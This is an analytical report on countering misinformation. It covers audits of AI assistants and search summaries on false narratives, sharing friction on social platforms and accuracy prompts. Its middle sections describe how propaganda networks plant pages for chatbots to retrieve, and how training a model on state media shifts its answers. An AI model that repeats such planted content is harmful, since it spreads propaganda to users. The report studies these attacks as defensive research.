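The assistants debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To compare AI answers with search links, NPR counted as failures only the answers that did not challenge the falsehood at all. By that measure, assistants failed less often than pages of links, and AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and debunked most of the narratives. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of them failed to debunk the narrative, so its poor result is based on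 fewer than 15 summaries. DuckDuckGo's results fell between the two.

The rule for search pages was generous, because a page passed if it had one sound result, even if a reader might have clicked on a false one. The assistants still did better. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at roughly the same rate as the search engines linked to them, so much of the assistants' advantage probably came from how they presented what they found. For example, when researchers asked about a supposed mass petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

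Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed than in answers that debunked the narrative. The sites may have contributed to the failures, or good pages may have been scarce for the harder questions, which would explain both the failures and the citations.

Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the test questions are rare and unrepresentative. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism and said it continuously fixes answers that users flag. The companies are right that the test can't show how often ordinary users get false answers. But the products faced the same questions, so the questions' rarity doesn't explain why some did worse than others.

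The objection about useful context is stronger against the three-quarters figure, because NPR did not count muddled answers as debunks. In one such answer, Meta AI affirmed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. That gave people who read the whole answer a reason to doubt the story, but not those who stopped after the first paragraph.

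### Data voids and planted pages

A data void is a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the search results. A newly invented story often starts in one because nobody has yet had a reason to rebut it. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

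Propagandists may try to exploit these gaps by publishing pages for assistants to find. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). NewsGuard said chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, disputed that account, objecting that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. Two later audits used other sets of false stories. In one, the British think tank Demos used stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions, according to the Euronews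 article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The other, *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, used fabrications from eight influence operations.

| Audit | False stories tested | Answers that repeated or served them |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions on Kremlin-linked claims | 5% of 416 |
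| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 narratives from one sanctioned group | 16.6% of about 3,000 |
| *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* | 63 fabrications from eight operations | 3% of 2,268 |

The rates vary partly because the researchers chose different stories and tested different models. Demos picked lurid claims, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, and its count included answers that treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. OpenAI replied that the study used a model it had since retired and had offered only to developers. Mistral also said that Demos had tested its raw model, not its finished assistant. The Demos figure is therefore a poor guide to what users of current assistants see.

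*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that 34 of the 416 answers cited Pravda websites, almost all in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's own stories. It attributed the citations to data voids rather than deliberate seeding, reasoning that successful seeding would have produced Pravda citations across many kinds of question. Looking for that spread would be a fair test of whether propaganda had broadly changed the models' training, but it is a weak test of whether pages were planted for retrieval, because a planted page is most likely to appear where there is nothing else to find. A data void and a deliberate attempt to fill it can both contribute to the same answer.

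The evidence counts against the idea that Pravda had widely corrupted assistants' answers by 2025. Maristany de las Casas found only two Pravda links in 300 responses about the war in Ukraine, although 18% of the responses cited some Russian state-attributed source. That share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded material to support a pro-Russian view. A user's wording can therefore steer retrieval towards bad sources without any planted pages.

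Seeding may work better when material from one source appears to come from many. Miller reports in *AI Manipulation* that the models in the Demos study cited the foundation's material through 437 different links. An assistant that treats agreement between websites as confirmation could count copies of the same story as independent reports. Blocking the original website would leave the copies in place.

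Published corrections can also fill gaps in the reliable information available to AI assistants. In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of those it had not. Fact-checkers tend to pick better-known fabrications, which may be easier to recognise for other reasons. However, the models tended to echo the vocabulary of corrections published before their training ended, which suggests that the corrections themselves helped.

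### What curated evidence adds

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving models evidence chosen by researchers. They asked 15 models to rate claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on its six-point scale, from True to Pants on Fire. The models worked from their own knowledge, with open web search where available, or with summaries of PolitiFact articles. The main comparison used 6,137 claims.

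They scored the results with a measure called macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model also gives. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose 30% of claims are False and a model calls every claim False. Its precision on that label is 0.3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is about 0.46. It scores zero on the other five labels, so its macro F1 is about 0.08. A near miss, such as choosing False when PolitiFact chose Pants on Fire, counts as fully wrong, so a model can score low without mistaking falsehoods for facts.

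*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that standard models working from their own knowledge scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 at fact-checking. Models designed to reason at greater length gained only 0.06 on average. With curated summaries, a version of GPT-4o achieved the best score, 0.90, up from 0.27 without them.

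Open web search had mixed results. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and adding the curated summaries raised it by only another 0.16. Nearly half of GPT-4o's search-based answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never gave links. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are not a reliable guide to how current assistants perform.

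DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning. The experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because every curated summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The system gave each model six summaries, and the matching one was among them 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the verdict. This doesn't show that a model could judge an unchecked claim from good evidence. Giving models these summaries is useful, but like Facebook's penalties, it requires somebody to have checked the claim first.

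### Language and state media

The supply of reliable pages also depends on the language of the question. In July 2026, Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China. When asked the kinds of questions ordinary users ask, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Mistral's assistant found no credible evidence for the petition against Taiwan's president when asked in English, but in Mandarin it said that millions had signed and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Mistral's blacklist evidently did not prevent this.

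Despite the overall gap, ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot did worse in English. Each chatbot gave only 20 such answers per language, so comparisons between individual products are rough. Meta AI's rise from 10% to 25%, for example, is a difference of three answers. Chatbots also repeated a larger share of claims about Taiwan (35%) than about the West (20%), perhaps because international media report less Taiwanese local news.

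Maristany de las Casas found that chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources at similar rates in five European languages. A likely reason is that the Russian state does not dominate the web in German or Spanish, while the Chinese state has far more control over what people publish in Mandarin.

State media can affect a model even without retrieval. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found text matching Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a widely used training dataset. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained an open model on additional state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

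Human raters judged commercial models' Chinese answers more favourable to China's government than their English ones in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but the training experiment shows how state media could cause it. The study measured favourable treatment, which can bias an answer without making any statement in it false. Banning websites at the retrieval stage would not remove a bias the model learned in training.

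### What carries over from downranking

Source ratings carry over well. A company can use the same rating to block a website, rank it lower or tell the model to describe it with caution. But the ratings keep the weaknesses they had on Facebook, where source penalties missed misleading stories from mainstream outlets. In retrieval, they can also miss reposts, like the RT article on the Azerbaijani site. Even a well-chosen source does not guarantee a faithful answer, since Xu and colleagues found that source quality and citation support were largely independent.

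Gradual demotion only partly carries over to AI assistants. In a feed, a post loses some viewers with each step down. In retrieval, demotion matters only if it pushes a page out of the small set that the model reads. If an assistant reads eight pages and 50 good ones exist, moving a bad page from fifth place to 60th removes it from the answer. If only three pages exist, the model reads the bad one wherever it ranks. Demotion is therefore least useful in a data void, where a topic has few reliable pages. There the company has to block the page, identify its publisher, or have the assistant say that it found no reliable evidence.

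An AI company could use a strike system that excludes a website after it publishes a set number of falsehoods. But someone who publishes pages for machines to read can move the text to a new domain with no strikes, and has less to lose than the owner of a Facebook page with followers and advertising income. Strikes might restrain an established outlet that wants to keep its place in AI answers, but none of these audits tested such a rule.

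Facebook's penalties relied on ratings from outside fact-checkers. With an AI assistant, the AI company and whoever supplies its search results mainly decide which sources to use and how to weigh them, though other businesses affect which sources are available. A Lawfare essay lists paywalls, blocks on web crawlers and commercial deals among the forces that shape AI answers. CyberScoop's opinion article *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* argues that slow licensing negotiations with news publishers leave assistants more dependent on state propaganda.

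Outsiders can see little of how AI assistants choose and weigh sources. Google doesn't publish its criteria for when an AI summary appears. Microsoft's AI summaries stopped appearing for the questions they had failed after NPR shared those questions with the company. Such a change protects everyone who asks them later, but users can't tell what the company removed or why.

Governments can influence which sources assistants use through sanctions, but it is unclear how EU sanctions on Russian outlets apply to chatbots that cite them. Maristany de las Casas wants the European Commission to clarify this and AI companies to keep a shared list of state-attributed sources, which they would either block or label. Any mistake in a shared list would affect every assistant that used it. Labelling is better when someone asks what a government's media are saying, because blocking the source would remove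 the evidence needed to answer.

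## Prompts and limits that slow sharing

Friction slows people down when they have seen a post and want to share it. Platforms have used confirmation screens, prompts to read an article first, and hard caps on forwarding.

| Measure | What triggers it | What the user sees | If the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's confirmation screen | Pressing "Share" on a link about COVID-19 | A short message with "Continue" and "Go back" buttons | Facebook cancels the share |
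| TikTok's confirmation screen | Trying to share a video that fact-checkers could not verify | A reminder that the video is unverified, with "cancel" and "share anyway" buttons | The user does not share the video |
| Twitter's read-first prompt | Retweeting an article without having opened it on Twitter | A suggestion to open it, with the option to retweet anyway | The user does not retweet the article |
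| WhatsApp's forwarding cap | Forwarding a message that has already passed through at least five chats | A double-arrow label and a limit of one chat at a time | The message reaches no further chats from that user |

### Facebook's screen for COVID links

In the most detailed trial of a confirmation screen, four Facebook employees compared two equal groups of users (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022, *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*). When people in one group tried to share a link that mentioned COVID-19, they saw a screen with basic facts about the website and a link to Facebook's COVID information page. The other group went straight to the usual box for adding a comment.

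When the screen appeared, people cancelled the share 45.82% of the time. They pressed "Go back" in only 4.51% of cases and clicked outside the screen, which also cancelled the share, in the other 41.31%. Pressing "Go back" is a clear decision, but people who clicked outside the screen may have had second thoughts, lost interest or wanted to get rid of a pop-up. People in the control group could also abandon a share at the comment box, but there is no figure for how often they did. The 45.82% is therefore poor evidence that nearly half of users reconsidered whether a link was true.

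A cancelled share reaches nobody, whatever the reason for cancelling, but the reason helps predict whether the effect would persist if the prompt were redesigned. If Facebook had required people to choose one of the two buttons, many of those who clicked outside the prompt might have pressed "Continue".

The comparison of views between the groups is better evidence. In the group with the screen, views of links that fact-checkers had confirmed as misinformation were 5.25% lower, and views of such links about health were 12.90% lower. Views of all links were only 0.44% lower, and views of all health links were 1.53% lower.

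These figures suggest that people held back false links more than true ones, but they don't prove it. The screen appeared only on COVID links, while the totals include many links that never triggered it. If misinformation was more often about COVID, or got more of its views from shares, its views would have fallen further even if people cancelled true and false shares at the same rate. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues did not report separate cancellation rates for true and false links.

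The screen also stopped true posts because it was triggered by topic. Facebook's software detected COVID-related wording with 98% accuracy but did not judge whether a claim was true. A link to a hospital's COVID testing hours could bring up the same screen as a link to a fake cure. The advantage is that Facebook can show the screen on the first share, without waiting for a fact-check.

*A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in a preliminary simulation. Friction alone reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality. Combining friction with teaching users the platform's standards raised quality, though too much friction could be counterproductive.

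People also got used to Facebook's screen. Among users who saw it at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth exposure, mostly by about the fifth. The screen still had some effect on these users, but they were the ones who most often tried to share COVID links. A measure that weakens for frequent sharers is less useful on a platform where about 1% of users produced most of the misinformation reshares.

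Like other trials on individual users, this one probably understates the effect of showing the screen to everyone, because the friends who would have seen a cancelled share could be in either group. This also makes it unclear why people who saw the screen viewed less misinformation themselves, which Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues do not explain. They describe all their results as statistically significant but give no sample size or margins of error.

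### TikTok's unverified videos

TikTok used a narrower trigger. Gina Hernandez, a product manager at the company, said that TikTok removes videos that fact-checkers confirm to be false and uses the prompt for videos they have reviewed but cannot verify. These videos carry a banner, and anyone who tries to share one sees a second warning.

In TikTok's test, viewers shared flagged videos at a 24% lower rate and liked them 7% less. Irrational Labs, the consultancy that designed the prompts with TikTok, reports the same 24% figure in *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* and adds that the comparison was with a control group. Neither company's announcement gives the number of users or the length of the test, and both companies had an interest in a good result. The flagged videos were unverified, so some of their claims may have been true.

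The test also combined the banner with the share screen. Liking a video did not bring up the share screen, so the fall in likes suggests that the banner had some effect of its own. The extra step before sharing may therefore account for only part of the 24%.

*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) reports a similar figure from a separate experiment, in which participants who had chosen to share false posts then saw a prompt. After a prompt of the kind already in use, 77.9% still shared, compared with 69.8% after a prompt that encouraged them to take another perspective and 66.3% after one that distracted them. Because the researchers compared people's choices before and after the prompt, some of the change could come from asking them twice.

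### Reading before retweeting

In June 2020, Twitter began testing a prompt for people about to retweet an article they had not opened. The University of Stirling's *Are you sure you want to share that?* quotes the company as saying it checked only for recent clicks on Twitter. Someone who had read the article in print or on the publisher's website could therefore still see the prompt.

TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* reports the results Twitter announced that September. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Some then decided not to retweet, but Twitter did not say how many. The Next Web pointed out that Twitter also did not say whether people shared less false news.

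Opening an article helps when its headline is more misleading than its text. For example, someone who opened the Chicago Tribune story about the doctor who died after a Covid vaccination could have learned that the cause of death was uncertain. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2025) suggests that political posts go viral mainly because people react to headlines and short summaries, so people may often miss such details. But if the article itself is false, reading it may make people believe it more.

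The prompt can also delay a share without preventing it. A Consumer Reports writer who tried to retweet an article about a poll on Covid deaths felt "shamed" into reading it, and then retweeted it. That is a good outcome for an accurate article, but because people can open an article and still share it, clicks are a weak measure of whether the prompt limits misinformation.

Before the 2020 US election, Twitter asked people to write a comment when they tried to retweet. According to Axios' *TikTok will prompt users when videos are flagged as misleading* (2021), Twitter said this reduced engagement but slowed the spread of misinformation.

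### WhatsApp's forwarding caps

WhatsApp can't use the same triggers because it encrypts messages and doesn't read them. According to WABetaInfo, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up when someone forwards it. Once a message has been forwarded through a chain of five or more chats, it gets a double arrow and the label "Forwarded many times". In April 2020, WhatsApp lowered the number of chats a user can forward such a message to at once from five to one.

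Users can't override the cap by pressing a button, as they can with a confirmation screen. They can still forward the message repeatedly, but this takes much more work (MacRumors, 2020). One chat can also be a large group, so when groups could have up to 256 members, a single forward could reach 255 other people.

About two weeks after the change, WhatsApp reported a 70% fall in "highly forwarded messages", according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). The figure includes both true and false messages that had travelled through many chats, and WhatsApp said that people forward useful information, jokes and prayers. The figure is also a before-and-after comparison from the early weeks of the pandemic, when what people wanted to forward may have been changing quickly. An earlier set of limits had reduced all forwards by 25%.

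The 70% may also include messages that kept spreading without the label, because someone who saves an image and sends it as a new message starts a new count. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily get around the limits. Among copies of content that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times, 59% lacked the mark.

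An earlier study, *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* by Melo, Vieira and colleagues, simulated the five-chat cap on networks of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, linking two groups if they had a member in common. It compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 forwards. The lowest limit slowed the spread of messages by a factor of ten or more, but did not stop highly viral ones from reaching the whole network.

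Slowing a message can still reduce its final audience if people lose interest before it arrives. In the same data, 80% of the images that people posted at least twice disappeared within two days. The simulation's main version did not limit how long a message could circulate, so it could keep spreading until it reached everyone. Neither study measured private chats, where most WhatsApp conversations take place, and the simulation predates the stricter one-chat cap.

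WhatsApp's forwarding labels do little to change what people think of a message. *Misinformation on Personal Messaging*, a survey of 2,000 people in the UK, found that few understood the labels as warnings about misinformation.

### From fewer shares to fewer views

Suppose a prompt lowers the probability of sharing by 24%, as in TikTok's test. In the earlier example with 1,000 first views, R falls from 0.9 to

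0.9 × 0.76 = 0.684,

and the total falls from 10,000 views to

1,000 / (1 − 0.684) ≈ 3,165.

Total views fall by 68%, although only sharing has changed. If people get used to the prompt and it reduces sharing by only 12%, total views are about 4,810, still less than half the original.

At R = 0.5, the same 24% cut lowers the total by only 19%, and at the detergent campaign's R of 0.041, by about 1%. TikTok's own videos may be closer to these cases than to the first, because its feed depends less on sharing.

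*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) provides a check on the example. The researchers fitted a more detailed model to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election, then simulated prompts that reduced sharing by different amounts.

| Cut in sharing | Fall in total engagement in the simulation | Fall in views from the simple formula with R = 0.77 |
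|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.2% | 14% |
| 10% | 26.4% | 25% |
| 20% | 40.3% | 40% |
| 40% | 55.6% | 57% |

The simple formula comes close to all four results if R is about 0.77. At that value, a 24% cut in sharing would lower the total by about 45%, so the 68% drop in the worked example better describes a post that depends unusually heavily on sharing. The match gives the formula only approximate support, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted posts and replies, while the formula estimates views.

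Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) point out in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* that their model also leaves out the network of connections between users and the platform's selection of content. An algorithm that promotes posts because people share them could increase the effect of a prompt, while one that finds new viewers for posts by other means could reduce it.

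No experiment described here has measured the multiplication directly. Facebook's trial found a much smaller fall in views of misinformation than its cancellation rate might suggest, but it was not designed to follow the chain of shares. A company could do that by showing the screen to whole clusters of connected users and comparing them with clusters that don't see it.

### Feeds without reshares

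In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested a much stronger change than a prompt. For three months around the 2020 US election, they removed every reshared post from the Facebook feeds of a random group of consenting users, and they measured beliefs as well as exposure.

The proportion of political news in those feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, according to the research team's summary in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Participants clicked and reacted less, and according to figures Iyer reports, they spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group. This helps explain why a company might hesitate to restrict sharing.

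The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation or other political attitudes, and they detected no change in how accurate people thought factual claims were. Participants' news knowledge fell, but it is uncertain whether the same would happen among all users. Andrew Guess explained that reshares carry potentially misleading posts, but even more content from trustworthy sources. Removing all reshares therefore removes trustworthy content too, as Facebook's COVID screen did on a smaller scale.

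The lack of a detectable change in beliefs is weaker evidence about the effects of misinformation than about the effects of reshares in general. Untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6% of the average participant's feed, so reducing that content by 30.6% removed about eight posts in every thousand.

Because everyone else could keep resharing, the experiment also can't show how a false claim would fare if a whole country shared less.

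### The part that needs a share button

In the worked example, the prompt itself makes people 24% less likely to share. Views fall by more than that because each prevented share also prevents the later shares it would have led to, an effect that depends on the share button.

An AI assistant's private answers don't spread from user to user (R is zero), so preventing 24% of the errors reduces the number of false answers by only 24%. For a 68% reduction, the company would have to prevent 68% of the errors. A pause in a conversation might still make a user think again, but it would benefit only that user.

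If someone copies an AI assistant's answer into a post or group chat, the platform's prompts and caps can slow its spread, though a cap like WhatsApp's would start counting forwards from zero.

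## Reminders to think about accuracy

Accuracy prompts are general reminders that a platform can show at any time as an advert, a tip or a short question, while confirmation screens appear only when someone tries to share. Because nobody has to check a claim first, a prompt can cover new rumours that fact-checkers haven't reached and encrypted messages that they can't see.

### The inattention account

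Supporters of these prompts argue that many people who share a false post could have recognised it as false, but were thinking about something else, such as whether their friends would like it. If so, a reminder should bring what they share closer to what they already believe.

*Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, a survey of 9,070 American social media users in spring 2020, compared which headlines people believed with which they would share. People asked to judge the accuracy of 20 headlines rated 67.7% of the true ones and 40.9% of the false ones as accurate. A separate group, asked only about sharing, said they would share 54.1% of the true headlines and 48.3% of the false ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

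Political headlines show a similar gap. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that people were 5.9 percentage points more willing to share a headline if it was true, but 19.3 points more willing if it suited their party. According to 1Cademy's *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), a set of notes on the paper, the team attributed 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33% to confusion (people thought the headline was true) and 16% to preference (they knew it was false and would share it anyway). A reminder can help only with the sharing caused by inattention.

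The survey of COVID headlines supports this explanation. The less accurate a headline seemed to people, the more the prompts reduced sharing of it. Tips on spotting false news worked no better than a question about the accuracy of one unrelated headline, so the benefit probably came more from the reminder than from anything people learned. By contrast, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* reports that Chinese readers were more willing to share a false claim when they believed it, and a reminder does little to correct a false belief.

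### A small example of discernment

Suppose 100 people each see one true headline and one false one. Without a reminder, 40 would share the true headline and 34 would share the false one. The difference, called sharing discernment, is 6 percentage points. With a reminder, 40 would still share the true headline, but only 31 would share the false one. Discernment would rise by 50%, to 9 points, although shares of the false headline would fall by only about 9%.

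A different message might discourage people from sharing in general, so that 34 would share the true headline and 28 the false one. False shares would fall by 18%, twice as much as with the reminder, but discernment would still be 6 points.

### From surveys to platforms

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, two leading advocates of accuracy prompts, pooled 20 survey experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 American participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, the prompts lowered people's average willingness to share false headlines by 3.4 points from 34.1, or 10%, and barely changed their willingness to share true ones. Discernment, the gap between the two, rose from 5.3 to 9.1 points, or 72%. Both percentages describe the same effect, but the second is much larger because discernment started so low.

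Pennycook and Rand included every eligible experiment regardless of its result, which guards against selective publication, but the same group designed them all. In the eight experiments with attention checks, they found no detectable effect among the participants who failed most of the checks, about a third of the total. Prompts may therefore be less effective on platforms, where people can easily scroll past them.

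The effect also appeared outside the United States. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, a prompt reduced people's willingness to share false claims about COVID-19 by 9.4%. However, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that the prompt did not improve sharing in countries where people were more inclined to believe the false claims. The inattention account predicts this, because a reminder can't make people doubt something they have already judged to be true.

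Most survey experiments show participants equal numbers of true and false headlines, but false ones are usually a small minority in a real feed. Butler, Prike and Ecker (2024) tested a combined prompt on 1,387 people and found that it still worked when false items were rare (*Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence*).

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports much larger tests of what people actually shared. In early 2023, a Meta team replaced some Facebook adverts with accuracy prompts for part of a sample of 33 million US users. Separately, academic researchers bought adverts on Twitter for four experiments in 2021 and 2022. Three covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content, and the fourth covered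 less active users who had not done so recently.

| Test | Outcome | Fall compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 survey experiments | Willingness to share false headlines | 10% |
| Survey in 16 countries | Willingness to share false claims | 9.4% |
| Facebook, users who had shared misinformation in the previous week | Probability of sharing misinformation within an hour | 2.6% |
| The same Facebook users | Probability of sharing misinformation over three weeks | None detected |
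| Twitter, 75,763 active earlier sharers | Amount of low-quality content shared | 3.7% |
| Twitter, those who saw at least one prompt | Amount of low-quality content shared | 6.3% |
| Twitter, 81,290 less active users | Amount of low-quality content shared | None detected |

All of these percentages are relative to the control group's level. In absolute terms, Lin and Pennycook report a fall of 0.057 percentage points (5.7 basis points) among the earlier sharers on Facebook. The relative fall of 2.6% therefore means that the probability of sharing misinformation in that hour went from about 2.19% to 2.13%, or roughly six fewer sharers per 10,000 people. The paper's methods section describes a scale ten times smaller, which would make it six per 100,000 but leave the relative fall unchanged.

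Only 6.5% of the Facebook sample had shared misinformation in the previous week. The prompts had no detectable effect on the other 93.5%, since there was almost no sharing to reduce.

The two Twitter figures differ because only about 60% of the people assigned to see the prompts saw any. If the adverts had no effect on the rest, the effect on people who saw them was about

3.7% / 0.6 ≈ 6.2%,

close to the 6.3% that Lin and Pennycook calculated by a more exact method.

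Even 6.3% is smaller than the effect in surveys. A survey participant has to look at the prompt, and the researchers know exactly which headlines are false. On Twitter, Lin and Pennycook had to classify most links by the website's reputation, and on Facebook they relied partly on software. Classification errors make a real effect look smaller. Survey headlines may also be less believable than the falsehoods people see in their feeds, and participants may misjudge what they would share. As in other trials on individual users, the prompts may have reduced what the control group saw and shared.

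On Facebook, the prompts led users who had previously shared misinformation to share about 3% fewer misinformation posts in the following hour, a significantly larger reduction than for other posts. The Twitter results were less clear. Users shared less low-quality content and about as much other content as before, but the proportion of their tweets that was low-quality did not change significantly.

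Lin and Pennycook argue that small reductions can add up as posts pass through a network. A 2.6% cut in everyone's sharing would lower total views by about 8% at the R of 0.77 that fitted the simulated election tweets. The effect would have to last as long as the post was spreading, but Facebook users saw an average of only 3.2 prompts in three weeks. On Twitter, where people saw about three a day in 50 different versions, the effect did not fade during the campaigns, which lasted 8 to 22 days. A platform would therefore probably have to keep showing varied prompts to the people most likely to share falsehoods, some of whom might object to being singled out.

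### The critics and the replies

A replication of one of the best-known experiments found a weaker effect. In the original study, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, asking people whether one unrelated headline was accurate raised discernment by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, 2021) repeated the experiment with 701 people and found no significant effect. After they added 882 more, the effect in the combined sample was 1.5 points. This was statistically significant, but they had not corrected for testing the data twice. In another of their analyses, the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it did not.

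They also noticed that the original team had predicted people would share fewer false headlines, but found instead that people became more willing to share true ones. In the replication, as in most later experiments, the change was in false headlines. FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists another replication attempt in Kyrgyzstan, India and the United States, and describes the results of both attempts as mixed.

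Pennycook and Rand reply that adding the outside replication to their 20 experiments barely changes the average effect. The two sets of results are compatible if the true effect is small, because a study of 701 people could easily miss it. The replication is good evidence that the original study overstated the effect, but much weaker evidence that prompts do nothing.

The critics also suspect that the effect fades within minutes. In the replication it seemed strongest for the first few headlines, though the evidence for this was weak. Pennycook and Rand found a somewhat larger effect on the first four headlines and a fairly steady one after that, but only within a single sitting of 20 to 30 headlines. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites an earlier field study on Twitter in which a single prompt improved the quality of the news people shared over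 24 hours. It also notes that people seem to respond less to such prompts the more often they see them.

Researchers also disagree about whether prompts work for conservatives. Some studies found no effect among American conservatives or Spanish far-right voters. To settle the matter, researchers on both sides jointly analysed 21 studies with 27,828 people in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, but in half of them the effect was significantly weaker than for Democrats or liberals.

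The 70 analyses used the same data, so they are not 70 separate confirmations. They still make it unlikely that prompts fail with conservatives in general, but the size of the partisan gap remains uncertain. Lin and Pennycook found no significant difference between the parties on Twitter.

### Nine methods in one experiment

Accuracy prompts are one of several ways to help people judge posts for themselves. These methods are hard to compare when each research team uses its own headlines and questions. *Combating misinformation*, a megastudy with 33,233 participants in the United States, tested nine prominent methods in the same setting, using true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics.

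Several methods in the megastudy improved discernment, both in judging accuracy and in deciding what to share. This makes it less likely that the benefits reported for any one method came from a team's choice of headlines. It also weakens the claim that inattention is the main problem, since methods that work in quite different ways also helped. However, the megastudy was a survey of people who knew they were being studied, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a platform's feed.

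### Teaching the tricks in advance

Inoculation prepares people for misinformation before they encounter it. It warns them that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened example with a rebuttal. Some versions address one false claim, while others teach people to recognize a technique found in many false claims, such as emotional manipulation or a false choice between two options. Unlike an accuracy prompt, inoculation tries to give people a skill they may not already have.

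That skill may last longer than a reminder. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that some inoculations made people rate misinformation as less reliable for at least a week, and for three months or more with short refreshers. Several of its authors have worked on inoculation. In a field study on YouTube, people shown inoculation videos as adverts were better at recognising manipulation techniques in headlines. The researchers could not tell whether those people then watched or shared fewer misleading videos.

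Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tried to measure sharing directly. In two Twitter campaigns, in 2021 and 2022, they targeted 967,640 users with either a 30-second video about emotional manipulation or a control video about children's learning. They then compared the emotional language in the two groups' posts and the reliability of the news sites the posts linked to, and found no meaningful difference. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group linked to an unreliable site.

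Most of the people in the treatment group never saw the video. To protect privacy, Twitter showed the adverts to only about 30% of the users on the researchers' lists and filled the remaining places with other people. About 25% of the targeted users then saw a video, so the proportion of the original sample that could have benefited was at most

0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%.

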